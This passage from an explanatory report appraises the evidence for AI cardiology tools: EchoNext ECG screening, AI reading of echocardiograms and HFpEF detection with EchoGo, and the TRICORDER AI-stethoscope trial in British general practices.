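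Differences in how ECG machines sample and filter the signal could cause errors, because a network trained on one kind of machine may respond to the processing. Otabor and colleagues had to halve the sampling rate of the Boston recordings, remove slow drift in the signal and rescale each lead before running the model. The database also lacked the atrial rate, one of the seven other values the model uses, so they entered zero, as the developers' instructions specify. Replacing the zeros with a typical value did not change the AUC. The only public evidence on how the cleared product performs across machines is the manufacturer's statement that it met its targets.

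### The case for a cheap flag

Elias argues that most forms of heart disease have no screening test, while cancer has tests such as mammograms and colonoscopies. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that about 400 million ECGs are done worldwide each year, and each could also serve as a screening test with little extra effort. People who would not otherwise be scanned would gain most, because a correct flag may lead to treatment years earlier.

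NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* supports this with a patient from the hospital's trial. A 45-year-old man came to the emergency department in Queens, New York, after four days of worsening breathlessness and a cough that followed exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal and a blood marker of heart damage was slightly raised. Doctors treated him for asthma and discharged him. EchoNext had rated his ECG as high-risk, and a follow-up echocardiogram showed advanced disease of the heart muscle. He carried a rare variant of the LMNA gene that can cause sudden death. His condition worsened despite drugs, and he had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis.

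The case shows that a flag can help doctors find a serious disease that an emergency team has missed. We can't tell from one success how many people had unnecessary scans for each patient like him, or how often the program missed someone. He also had symptoms and an abnormal blood test, so a more suspicious doctor might have ordered the scan anyway.

The trial that found him, SAGE, tests whether AI-guided ECG screening in emergency departments improves the detection and management of structural heart disease. It began in eight departments and was due to end in 2026. SAGE offers patients a scan because the model flagged them, so it should measure the effect of acting on the flags, which the silent run could not. It has not yet reported results, so EchoNext still lacks the kind of trial evidence that EAGLE provided for the Mayo model.

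Other trials are under way. In the Montreal Heart Institute's HEART-AI trial, doctors see EchoNext scores for randomly chosen patients, with the aim of shortening the time to diagnosis (MedPath's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Interpretation*). A US government grant funds a project in six emergency departments, according to FindATrial's *Using AI to find hidden structural heart problems from ECGs*. Mayo Clinic's *Electrocardiogram and Focused Cardiac Ultrasound for Enhanced Cardiac Disease Screening* describes a study of adults with no symptoms and no medical reason for an echocardiogram. The study combines an AI-read ECG with a quick ultrasound and has a planned enrollment of 10,500, according to Veeva's *A Study of Electrocardiogram and Focused Cardiac Ultrasound*. These adults are similar to the group in which the PPV is least certain.

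The developers have a financial interest in the outcome. Elias founded Pathway Labs, which sells EchoNext, NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in the company, and Columbia has applied for a patent. The program is already free to clinicians through OpenEvidence, a platform that 650,000 US doctors use, so it may spread before the SAGE results are available.

Even if the software is free, the follow-up scans cost money. At the cleared threshold and a prevalence of 5%, 400 million ECGs would produce about 109 million flags, 94 million of them false. The actual number would be lower, because many people have several ECGs a year. Software of this kind can also be expensive. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospital outpatient departments about $136 for each AI-read ECG, according to Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*. At that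 rate and 5% prevalence, each true case found would cost about $3,700 before any scans.

### Choosing whom to screen

Screening only people who are more likely to be ill raises the prevalence and therefore the PPV. *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026) describes a model that uses health records to select suitable patients and then screens their ECGs.

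To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a health system has 10,000 adults with ECGs, 500 of whom have structural heart disease. A record-based model picks 3,000 of the adults, including 350 of the 500. The example uses EchoNext's sensitivity and specificity from the FDA summary.

| | Screen everyone | Screen the chosen 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 369 | 258 |
| Healthy people flagged | 2,356 | 657 |
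| PPV | 13.5% | 28% |
| Ill people missed | 131 | 242 |

Selection cuts the number of false alarms per true case from about six to between two and three, but it nearly doubles the missed cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how many scans the clinic can do. The example is optimistic because it keeps specificity constant. Healthy people selected for their risk factors are likely to have ECGs that look more like those of ill people, so the program would wrongly flag a larger share of them.

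Using health records to choose whom to screen can also miss the people screening is meant to help. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has a sparse record and may look low-risk for that reason. TARGET-AI, a 2026 framework for this kind of selection, had a related problem when its developers tested it on the Boston hospital's data. They took the diagnoses from discharge summaries, as Otabor and colleagues note, and those summaries don't include undiagnosed disease.

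Ranking patients can help even after doctors have ordered the scans. Otabor and colleagues calculated that if the Boston clinic could scan only a tenth of its patients, choosing those with the highest EchoNext-Mini scores would find 19% of the structural heart disease, compared with 10% with random selection. Nine in ten of those scans would show disease. Doctors already put urgent cases first, so the real gain would be smaller.

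## Reading heart ultrasound: a measurable target and a disputed one

Patients flagged by EchoNext are sent for an echocardiogram. The sonographer operating the scanner usually records 60 to 120 short videos and takes the measurements, and a cardiologist reviews them and signs the report. Some AI programs now measure or describe the heart as these readers would, and randomised trials support that use. Other programs diagnose disease from the same videos. One of them, EchoGo Heart Failure, found 88% of cases in the test that supported its US clearance, but 6 of 20 in a small study that checked it against pressures inside the heart.

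### Measuring the ejection fraction

The ejection fraction compares two volumes of the left ventricle:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) / volume when full

A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 58%. To estimate each volume, the sonographer traces the ventricle's inner wall on a video frame, and software slices the outline into thin discs and adds up their volumes. A disc's volume depends on the square of its width, so if the sonographer traces the contracted ventricle 5% too wide, the software gets 55 ml instead of 50, and the ejection fraction drops to 54%. Doctors consider an implanted defibrillator when the ejection fraction falls to about 35%, so small differences in tracing can change treatment.

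*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared a program with 25 sonographers at this task. The researchers trained the program on 144,184 videos from Stanford and tested it on 3,495 older scans from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. They randomly assigned either the program or a sonographer to trace each scan. One of ten cardiologists then adjusted the tracing without knowing its source. When asked to guess the source, the cardiologists were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest.

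The main measure was how often the cardiologist changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points. This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, here five points.

| | AI tracing | Sonographer tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the result by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Change moved the patient across the 35% line | 1.3% | 3.1% |
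| Final result differed by more than 5 points from the original clinical report | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Median time for the sonographer | 0 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Median time for the cardiologist | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

The difference in the first row was 10.4 points in the program's favour (95% interval 7.7 to 13.2), so the program was superior to the sonographers as well as noninferior.

Cardiologists changed the program's result substantially in only 17% of scans, yet their final figure differed substantially from the original report in half of scans. He et al. attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. The 17% therefore understates how much independent readers would disagree. On the fairer comparison with the original report, the program still leads, but by only 4.5 percentage points.

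The trial excluded the hardest scans, 274 of the 3,769 screened (7.3%), because sonographers could not trace the ventricle in them. Among the poor-quality scans that remained, the program did no better than the sonographers.

### Drafting the whole report

Newer programs draft the entire report. The Next Web's *EchoPrime* describes one from Cedars-Sinai, published in February 2026, that outperformed single-task programs across 23 benchmarks. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, presented at the American Heart Association's meeting in November 2026, tested such drafting at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California. One of its two lead investigators, David Ouyang, was also the last-named author of the 2023 trial.

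The investigators randomly assigned a program, a sonographer or a cardiologist to draft the report on each existing scan. A different cardiologist, who did not know where the draft came from, then corrected and finalised it. According to Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the investigators planned to include 1,200 patients. They counted a draft as substantially changed if the final report differed from it on any key element, such as the ejection fraction, the size of a chamber, the severity of a valve problem or the pressure in the right ventricle.

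Cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human ones, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*. The result met the trial's criterion for noninferiority, but the registry entry does not give the margin. With 400 AI drafts and 800 human ones, the 95% interval around the 0.9-point difference would run from about −5 to +7 points, so the result could pass only if the margin was about six or seven points or more. That is looser than the five-point margin in the 2023 trial.

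The 50% change rate is high partly because the rule behind it is strict. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved, told O'Sullivan that a change in one of 15 parameters was enough, even a change of a single grade in the severity of a leaking valve. If the parameters changed independently, a 4.5% chance of change in each would produce a 50% rate overall. The rule also counts trivial and dangerous errors equally. Tadwalkar noted that the program did better on the heart's pumping function and worse on aortic stenosis and pressures in the right heart. A draft that understates aortic stenosis could delay a valve replacement.

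The pooled human figure also combines two groups that performed differently. The program performed about as well as the sonographers but not as well as the cardiologists. Tadwalkar considers the sonographers the more relevant comparison because they prepare most drafts in practice.

That choice matters even more for reading time. The headline result was that cardiologists took 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft and 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. But cardiologists working from a sonographer's draft took 282 seconds, only eight seconds longer than the 274 they took with an AI draft. The mean saving in the 2023 trial was also eight seconds. AI drafts would save more of the sonographer's time, or more of the cardiologist's time in clinics where cardiologists start from a blank report.

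Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, adds that the cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones and that AI assistance made reports more consistent. Final reports agreed more closely with the original clinical reports when the program wrote the draft. Consistency helps doctors follow a patient over several years, but two reports can agree and both be wrong. The trial measured corrections by cardiologists who had already seen the draft, so its evidence supports AI drafting with a cardiologist's review but does not cover AI reporting without it.

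Trials of other echocardiography tasks have been less favourable. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read scans with and without AI advice. Their average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883 with the advice, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.064), and none accepted the advice consistently. *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarises a trial of stress echocardiography, which scans the heart under exertion. Doctors using an AI tool did not meet the noninferiority margin when choosing whom to refer for angiography.

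### A disease without an agreed everyday test

Heart failure means that the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at raised pressure. In about half of US cases the ejection fraction is normal (50% or more), and doctors call this heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF). In HFpEF the ventricle is usually stiff and fills poorly. If it holds only 80 ml when full and pumps out 48 ml, its ejection fraction is 60%, slightly higher than that of the 120 ml ventricle above, which pumps out 70 ml. Pressure builds up behind the stiff ventricle, in the left atrium and the lungs, and the patient becomes breathless.

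The most direct test for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF) is right heart catheterisation. A doctor threads a thin tube through a vein into an artery of the lung and measures the wedge pressure, an estimate of the pressure in the left atrium. A common definition of HFpEF requires a wedge pressure of at least 15 mmHg at rest or 25 mmHg during exercise. Some patients have abnormal pressure only during exercise, so a resting test misses them. The procedure is invasive, and few hospitals routinely do the exercise version.

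Most doctors therefore rely on symptoms, blood tests, ultrasound measurements and scores that combine them. The H2FPEF score gives points for factors such as obesity, age and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The HFA-PEFF score relies more on ultrasound and a blood marker of heart strain. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Echocardiography Platform for Detecting Heart Failure* (Hall, 2022) cites a 2021 comparison by Sanders-van Wijk and colleagues in which, according to its title, the two scores "largely disagree". Both scores also leave many patients in an indeterminate range.

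### How a model inherits its labels

With a large enough dataset, a model can average out many of the random mistakes doctors made in the training diagnoses, but it learns mistakes that follow a pattern. For example, when clinical criteria usually miss patients whose pressure rises only during exercise, those patients are labeled healthy in the training data, and the model learns to classify similar hearts as healthy.

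A hypothetical example shows how this affects measured accuracy. Suppose catheter tests would find HFpEF in 500 of 1,000 patients. Clinical criteria identify 350 of them and wrongly diagnose 50 of the others. Model A's diagnoses always match the clinical criteria, and Model B's always match the catheter tests.

| | Sensitivity against clinical criteria | Specificity against clinical criteria | Sensitivity against catheter | Specificity against catheter |
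|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B | 87.5% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

A study that used clinical criteria as its reference standard would pick Model A and reject a model that is never wrong about the disease. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, because the error is in the reference standard.

### EchoGo Heart Failure

Ultromics, a company in Oxford, built EchoGo Heart Failure with the Mayo Clinic. The program takes one short video of the heart's four chambers and returns a yes-or-no answer for HFpEF. It accepts only scans with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, so a reader or another program has to measure this correctly first. For patients near 50%, the usual disagreement between readers can determine whether EchoGo runs.

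The FDA (2022) cleared the program in November 2022 through the 510(k) route, by comparison with software for monitoring intensive-care patients. Innolitics' *EchoGo Heart Failure* (2022), a consultancy's summary of the submission, reports a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 82.0%. Ultromics reports a specificity of 83%, which is within the 95% interval of 78.6% to 85.0%.

Ultromics tested the program in a case-control study, which starts from people whose diagnosis is already known. It included 646 patients with HFpEF and 639 without, from eight US sites. Such studies often overstate accuracy because they tend to compare clear cases with clearly different controls and leave out the doubtful patients doctors want help with. Their prevalence is also artificial. With half the patients ill, 83% of EchoGo's positive results would be correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten had HFpEF,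 35% would be correct, even if the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### Scans without an answer

EchoGo gave no usable answer for 7.3% of the scans in its clearance test. A second version, which the FDA (2024) cleared in September 2024, gave none for 7.4%. Its sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 86.1% exclude those patients, according to Innolitics' *EchoGo Heart Failure (2.0)* (2024). If unusable results were equally common among ill and healthy patients, the second version correctly identified about 84% of all ill patients and 80% of all healthy ones.

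A missing result is safer than a guess, because the doctor knows to use another test. But patients without a result may be more likely than average to have HFpEF, because obesity raises the risk of the disease and makes ultrasound images harder to obtain. The rate of missing results also varies between products. A related Ultromics program for cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle, gave no classification in 14.0% of cases, according to Innolitics' *EchoGo Amyloidosis (1.0)*.

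The answers EchoGo does give are not fully stable. It returned the same result every time in the repeatability test. But in the reproducibility test, which normally varies the input (for example, by using another clip of the same heart), agreement for the second version was 82.6% for positive results and 82.4% for negative ones.

### Checking EchoGo against catheter pressures

*Invasive haemodynamic validation of an artificial intelligence echocardiographic tool* (Sachar, Latz and colleagues, 2026) compared EchoGo with catheter measurements in 47 patients with suspected HFpEF at the University of Chicago. Of these patients, 28 had pressures measured both at rest and during exercise. One of the nine researchers works for Ultromics. The table shows the results beside those of the clearance test. The slope in the third row is the rise in wedge pressure for each extra litre of blood the heart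 pumps per minute.

| Reference standard | Patients | Patients with HFpEF | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases and controls (clearance test) | 1,285 | 646 | 87.8% | 82.0% |
| Wedge pressure at rest or during exercise | 28 | 20 | 30% | 88% |
| Slope of pressure against blood flow | 25 | 22 | 27% | 100% |
| Resting pressure only (19 other patients) | 19 | 16 | 62% | 67% |

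The Chicago samples are tiny. The specificity of 100% is based on three healthy people. The sensitivity of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%, and even the upper end is far below 87.8%. The reference standard changed, but the patients were also harder to diagnose, since their doctors had been unsure enough to order an invasive test. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

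The definition of HFpEF still affects the results. By the slope, 22 of the 25 patients with complete data (88%) had HFpEF, compared with 71% by wedge pressure in a slightly larger group. EchoGo's specificity rose from 88% under the wedge pressure definition to 100% under the slope definition, and its negative predictive value fell from 33% to 16%, with no change to the software.

EchoGo's training helps explain what it missed. Its developers used 6,756 clips from the Mayo Clinic, with diagnoses made by experts from clinical criteria. Only a minority of those patients had undergone a catheter test, and none had undergone one during exercise. In Chicago, patients with a positive EchoGo result had a higher median wedge pressure at rest than those with a negative one (20 against 15 mmHg), but the same median pressure during exercise (30 mmHg). The program seems to recognise advanced disease that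 is visible at rest. Early disease may be barely visible in a video of a resting heart, in which case better labels would help only partly.

Among the 25 patients with an indeterminate H2FPEF score, the program flagged five as having HFpEF, and four of them did, a PPV of 80%. The paper's abstract says the program correctly identified 80% of the patients in this group with confirmed HFpEF, but the program found 4 of those 18, or 22%. Overall it classified 10 of the 25 correctly, and calling all of them ill would have been right for 18.

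Earlier validations reported better results, but Sachar and colleagues note that those studies relied mainly on clinical and imaging criteria. *Association of a Novel Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Model With Invasive Hemodynamics* (Hamid, Akerman and colleagues, 2026) used catheter data, though Ultromics employees were among the researchers. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction*, a review of such programs, found AUCs between 0.761 and 0.883 against invasive measurements. EchoGo's second version had an AUC of 0.947 in its case-control test. The review warns that agreeing with guidelines or experts is a different task from detecting raised pressure, and it found no prospective studies of how these programs affect patients.

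### Why measurement is easier to check

Ejection fraction also lacks a perfect reference. Two cardiologists often differ by more than five points on the same scan, and the trials measured agreement between readers rather than accuracy against a true value. But researchers have measured how much cardiologists disagree, so they can tell whether a program stays within that range. A cardiologist can also see the traced outline on the screen and correct it. EchoGo gives the doctor a yes or no, or in the second version a score from 0 to 100%, which the doctor cannot confirm by looking at the video. Checking it properly requires a catheter test, which the program might have helped the patient avoid.

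On current evidence, AI meets the standard for a first measurement of ejection fraction, provided a cardiologist reviews it. It comes close to the standard for drafting whole reports, where aortic stenosis is its clearest weak point. For HFpEF, a positive result can add some confidence when a doctor already suspects the disease, but a negative result cannot rule it out.

### A modelled estimate of benefit

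In July 2026, Ultromics announced an evaluation of EchoGo by the American Heart Association's AI Assessment Lab. According to *AI could help ID hidden heart failure nine months earlier* (Hodson, 2026), the evaluation estimated 477 lives saved, 406 fewer hospital admissions and 564 fewer emergency visits per 10,000 patients over five years. It also estimated that EchoGo could have identified HFpEF an average of 263 days earlier among patients whose diagnosis would otherwise have been late.

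The evaluation used real scans and clinical records that Dandelion Health, a data company, had assembled, but the benefits are calculations of what might have happened if doctors had used EchoGo. The number of lives saved depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on a flag and how much treating patients earlier lowers the death rate, and the announcement gives neither. It also omits sensitivity and specificity, and leaves unclear whether the 10,000 are all patients scanned or only those with HFpEF.

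The estimate of 477 lives saved amounts to one death prevented for every 21 patients. If half the doctors ignored the flag, as happened in the Mayo Clinic's ECG trial, the benefit would roughly halve. The Assessment Lab says it operates independently, though the association's investment arm has put money into Ultromics.

### The makers' reply

Ultromics argues that EchoGo should be compared with current practice, which misses many of these patients. In DOTmed's *Ultromics receives FDA clearance for its breakthrough device EchoGo Heart Failure*, the company puts the average sensitivity of existing methods at 74% and specificity at 65%, based on nine publications. Ultromics also says that EchoGo correctly identified 68% more patients with HFpEF than clinical algorithms in its independent test. Hall repeats an estimate that 75% of cases are misdiagnosed.

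The argument is persuasive because few breathless patients will ever have a catheter test during exercise, and a program that runs on a scan they have already had could find some whom nobody would otherwise investigate. EchoGo also leaves far fewer patients without an answer than the scores do. In Chicago, 53% of patients had an indeterminate H2FPEF score.

But the 74% and 65% come from other patients and other reference standards, so they can't be compared directly with EchoGo's 87.8% and 82%. The reply also weakens the evidence for EchoGo, because if doctors so often get this diagnosis wrong, tests that use clinical diagnoses as the correct answer are unreliable too, including those in which EchoGo did well.

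Ultromics says that underdiagnosis is worst among women and people of colour, because the normal ranges for heart measurements come mostly from white men. The modelled evaluation found a greater likelihood of benefit in non-white patients. The Chicago study observed patients directly, of whom 83% were women and 79% were Black. Among the 28 with full catheter data, EchoGo gave 21 a negative result, and 14 of those 21 had the disease.

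## The AI stethoscope in 205 British general practices

Most people with heart failure see a general practitioner (GP) before anyone scans their heart. Even so, 70% to 80% of new diagnoses in Britain follow an emergency hospital admission, according to the trial protocol *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025). A GP who suspects heart failure orders a blood test for a hormone that rises when the heart is failing, then refers the patient for an echocardiogram. The trial aimed to reduce emergency diagnoses by giving GPs a better stethoscope, which the researchers hoped would help them suspect the disease earlier.

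Researchers at Imperial College London gave 96 practices an AI stethoscope and left 109 others to work as usual. A year later, the practices with the device had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. Clinicians had used it on fewer than one in fifty of their registered patients. Patients examined with it received many more diagnoses than similar patients elsewhere, but clinicians had chosen whom to examine, which may explain some of the difference.

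### Fifteen seconds of sound and ECG

The device is the Eko DUO, made by the Californian company Eko Health. It is about the size of a playing card and has a microphone and two electrodes. A clinician holds it against the upper left edge of the patient's breastbone for 15 seconds while it records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, which measures the heart's electrical activity from one angle instead of twelve. The recording goes to the clinician's phone and then to the company's servers, where three algorithms each return a yes or a no.

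- The first looks for an ejection fraction of 40% or less.
- The second looks for atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke.
- The third looks for valve disease by listening for a murmur, the sound of turbulent blood flow.

The first algorithm is adapted from the Mayo Clinic network used in the EAGLE trial. Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) explain in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* that Mayo retrained the network on single leads from 35,970 ECGs, each with a matching echocardiogram. The version they tested did not use the heart sounds and was not trained to detect heart failure with a higher ejection fraction, such as HFpEF.

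### Accuracy before the trial

Bachtiger and colleagues tried the device on 1,050 people attending London clinics for an echocardiogram, 105 of whom had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. At the breastbone position that TRICORDER later used, the AUC was 0.85, the sensitivity 84.8% and the specificity 69.5%. The review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites an AUC of 0.85 from a study of 2,960 US adults.

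When Imperial announced the trial, it quoted better figures, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% (O'Hare, in *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*). These match the best result in the London study, which needed a second recording with the patient's thumbs on the electrodes and a formula that the team had fitted to 60% of the same patients. The remaining 40% included only about 37 people with a low ejection fraction. GPs in the trial made one recording, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

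The murmur algorithm has performed worse in independent testing. *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform* (2025) tested it on 1,029 people at a US academic medical centre, with echocardiograms as the reference standard. Only 79% of the 4,081 recordings were good enough to analyse. The sensitivity for valve disease was 39.3% and the specificity 82.3%. The algorithm did better on moderate-to-severe and severe disease, finding 88.9% of narrowed aortic valves, 75.0% of leaking aortic valves and a little over 60% of narrowed or leaking mitral valves.

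The 39.3% appears to be a share of recordings instead of people, because confidence intervals that narrow require about 3,300 observations, which is close to the number of usable recordings and three times the number of participants. If so, a murmur audible at only one of the four chest positions would count as one success and three failures, and the software probably flagged more than 39.3% of people with valve disease at least once. The journal later published a correction to the study, then a reply to the correction (*Reply to* (2025)). The figures here are from the original version.

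Murmurs are also an imperfect sign of valve disease, because diseased valves can be quiet and healthy ones can produce murmurs. *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* (McDonald, Gales and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on echocardiogram results instead, which reached an AUC of 0.83. GPs' accuracy with a stethoscope is a low standard for comparison, though. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* reports that their sensitivity for significant valve disease is 44% and their specificity is 69%.

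The rhythm algorithm has less evidence behind it. Eko's software for atrial fibrillation and murmurs received US clearance in 2020 after tests on existing recordings, some from the MIT-BIH heartbeat collection (Innolitics, 2020).

### The main result

TRICORDER assigned whole practices at random, as RAPIDx AI did with hospitals. The trial set no rules about which patients to examine. Each practice in the device group received one training session and a clinical guideline, approved by the regional health authorities, for acting on the results. The main outcome was the number of new diagnoses of any type of heart failure in patients' records.

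Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *The Lancet*. The practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients and the others had 851,242. Over 12 months, 972 clinicians performed 12,725 examinations. The rate of heart failure diagnoses with the device was 0.94 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device did not shift diagnoses from hospitals to the community, and across whole practices it did not significantly raise diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

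The raw counts give a different ratio, 0.82. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial's own account, by Medcalf, reports 1,342 new cases in the device group and 1,984 in the other, or 1.91 and 2.33 per 1,000 registered patients. Taken at face value, this would mean the stethoscope reduced diagnoses by nearly a fifth, which is implausible for a device used on so few patients.

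The most likely reason for the gap is the statistical model. The protocol specified a regression with the practice as a random effect, which gives each practice its own underlying rate of diagnosis and compares typical practices. Adding up all the patients instead gives more influence to practices with unusually many diagnoses. For example, if three practices without the device recorded 15, 16 and 40 diagnoses, and three with it recorded 20 each, all with 10,000 patients, the pooled ratio would be 60 to 71, or 0.85. The regression compares rates on a logarithmic scale, where the typical value of 15, 16 and 40 is about 21, so its ratio would be about 0.94.

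Age cannot explain the gap. Patients in the device group were a year older on average (44.5 versus 43.5), so they should have had slightly more heart failure, and adjusting for age would lower the ratio further below 1.

### What 12,725 examinations could have changed

The examinations amount to 1.8% of the registered patients in the device group, or less if some people had more than one. An effect confined to that group is heavily diluted in the total:

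overall ratio = 1 + f × (R − 1)

R is the factor by which the device multiplies diagnoses among the people examined, and f is the share of a practice's heart failure diagnoses that would have arisen among those people without the device. The value of f is 1.8% if they were average patients and 5.4% if they had three times the average risk. The table uses R = 1.5, a moderate benefit, and R = 2.33, the ratio that the trial team reported for examined patients.

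| Risk of the people examined | f | Overall ratio if R = 1.5 | Overall ratio if R = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Three times average | 5.4% | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Five times average | 9.1% | 1.05 | 1.12 |

In the top row, a device that more than doubled diagnoses among examined patients would raise the total by about 2%, too small an increase to distinguish from no effect in this trial. But GPs do not choose at random whose hearts to listen to. If the examined patients had three or five times the average risk, doubling their diagnoses would have raised the total by 7% to 12%, well outside the trial's interval. Dilution can therefore hide a moderate benefit, but it does not easily explain the absence of a large one.

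The protocol had set a target that the device was never likely to reach. It assumed at least 60 examinations per practice a year and aimed to detect a rise from about 17 heart failure diagnoses to 22. One examination in 12 would have had to produce a diagnosis that nobody would otherwise have made. In EAGLE the figure was about one in 200. (The protocol also describes the target as a 22% increase, but its underlying rates, 0.62 and 0.79 per 1,000, differ by 27%.)

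Practices made an average of 133 examinations each, more than twice the planned minimum. At EAGLE's yield, all 12,725 examinations would have added about 64 diagnoses, an increase of less than 5%. Low use therefore doesn't fully explain the result, although Imperial describes it as the main reason.

### Why clinicians stopped

The average also doesn't show how unevenly practices used the device. By the end of the year, 70% of them had stopped using it or used it rarely, according to *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* by the British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial. Across all 972 users, the examinations average about one per clinician per month.

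Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, told Medcalf that the device added steps to routine care and connected poorly with electronic health records. According to the protocol, clinicians had to install an app on their own phones and pair each phone with every stethoscope in the practice. During the appointment, they had to make the recording through the app, over a working internet connection, and the result came back to the phone. The recording takes 15 seconds, but the other steps can take up a noticeable part of a short consultation.

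The trial team warned in its protocol that clinicians might not keep using the device for long if they weren't required to use it. The team planned a review after six months and listed remedies in case practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month, including repeat training, moving devices to new practices and linking the system to patient records. The average over the year was 11 a month, so a rule of this kind could miss that a minority of keen practices made most of the recordings.

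A positive result also gave the GP more work, because the patient then needed a blood test and perhaps a scan. According to the protocol, only 10% of patients complete the British referral route for these tests on time. Two-thirds of the people whom the device flagged for heart failure, and who went on to a blood test or scan, did not have the condition.

If anything, that false alarm rate makes the device look better than it is. With the accuracy measured in London, only 24% of flags would be correct even in an echocardiography clinic where one patient in ten has a low ejection fraction. The trial's figure of about a third is probably higher because it covers only the flagged patients who had further tests, whom doctors had reason to pursue, and because it presumably counts any type of heart failure as a correct flag. These numbers support the researchers' advice that GPs should use the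 device on people with symptoms and not for routine checks on healthy people.

The tool may also miss many cases. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on the *Lancet* paper under a blog post, puts the trial's sensitivities between 20% and 40%, with specificity above 90%. Klinglmueller could not find how the team had determined who was truly ill. If the team used the diagnoses in patients' records, the missed cases would include many people with a type of heart failure that the algorithm does not look for.

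### Twice the diagnoses among the people examined

The trial first made headlines at a cardiology congress in August 2025, but those reports contained almost nothing about the comparison between practices. They said that people examined with the device were more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (2.33 times as likely), atrial fibrillation (3.45 times) and valve disease (1.92 times). The 205 practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients, most without symptoms of heart failure, but Euronews (2025) reported that all of them had such symptoms.

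Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, objected in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that these ratios do not come from the randomised comparison. The team compared people examined with the device to similar patients from the control practices who had had at least one face-to-face consultation. It could link only about half of the examined patients to their records, so the comparison leaves out the rest. The intervals are wide, 1.28 to 4.26 for heart failure and 1.09 to 3.40 for valve disease, which suggests that these ratios rest on dozens of diagnoses, not hundreds. For atrial fibrillation the interval is 2.24 to 5.32.

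Lumley credits the researchers and *The Lancet* with putting the randomised result first in the paper, but gives no such credit to the journal's publicity, which said the stethoscopes "show promise". Eko Health's press release, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), also led with the increased detection among examined patients.

The comparison suffers from confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for the examination is linked to the disease. A GP uses a stethoscope with a heart failure algorithm when a patient is breathless or has swollen ankles. Klinglmueller points out that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. The matching apparently used a propensity score, which is each patient's chance of being examined, estimated from their records. Comparing patients with similar scores removes most of the effect of recorded differences,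 such as age and existing illnesses.

Matching cannot adjust for what the records leave out, most importantly a GP's suspicion. Suppose that a third of the examined patients are breathless, against 8% of their matched controls, and that 5% of breathless people and 0.5% of the others are diagnosed with heart failure within a year. The rates would then be 2.0% among the examined patients and 0.86% among the controls, which gives the published ratio of 2.33 even if the device contributes nothing.

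Nobody knows whether the real imbalance was that large. Researchers could check for selection by counting diagnoses of a disease that also causes breathlessness but that the device cannot detect, such as chronic lung disease. If examined patients received more of those diagnoses too, that would be evidence of selection.

The atrial fibrillation result is the most believable of the three, because doctors confirm that condition with an ECG and the device records one. Even so, a GP who has just felt an irregular pulse has a good reason to use the device, and that patient might have had an ECG anyway. The dilution table gives a second reason to doubt the heart failure result. A true ratio of 2.33 fits the randomised result only if the examined patients had no more than average risk, but they were older and sicker than average. The device most likely helped some of the people examined, but by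 much less than the headline ratio implies.

### The Nigerian trial

A randomised trial in Nigeria did find twice as many cases with the same stethoscope. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) studied women who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year. Pregnancy can weaken the heart muscle, and the symptoms resemble those of pregnancy. Nigeria has the world's highest reported rate of this disease, about one in 100 deliveries.

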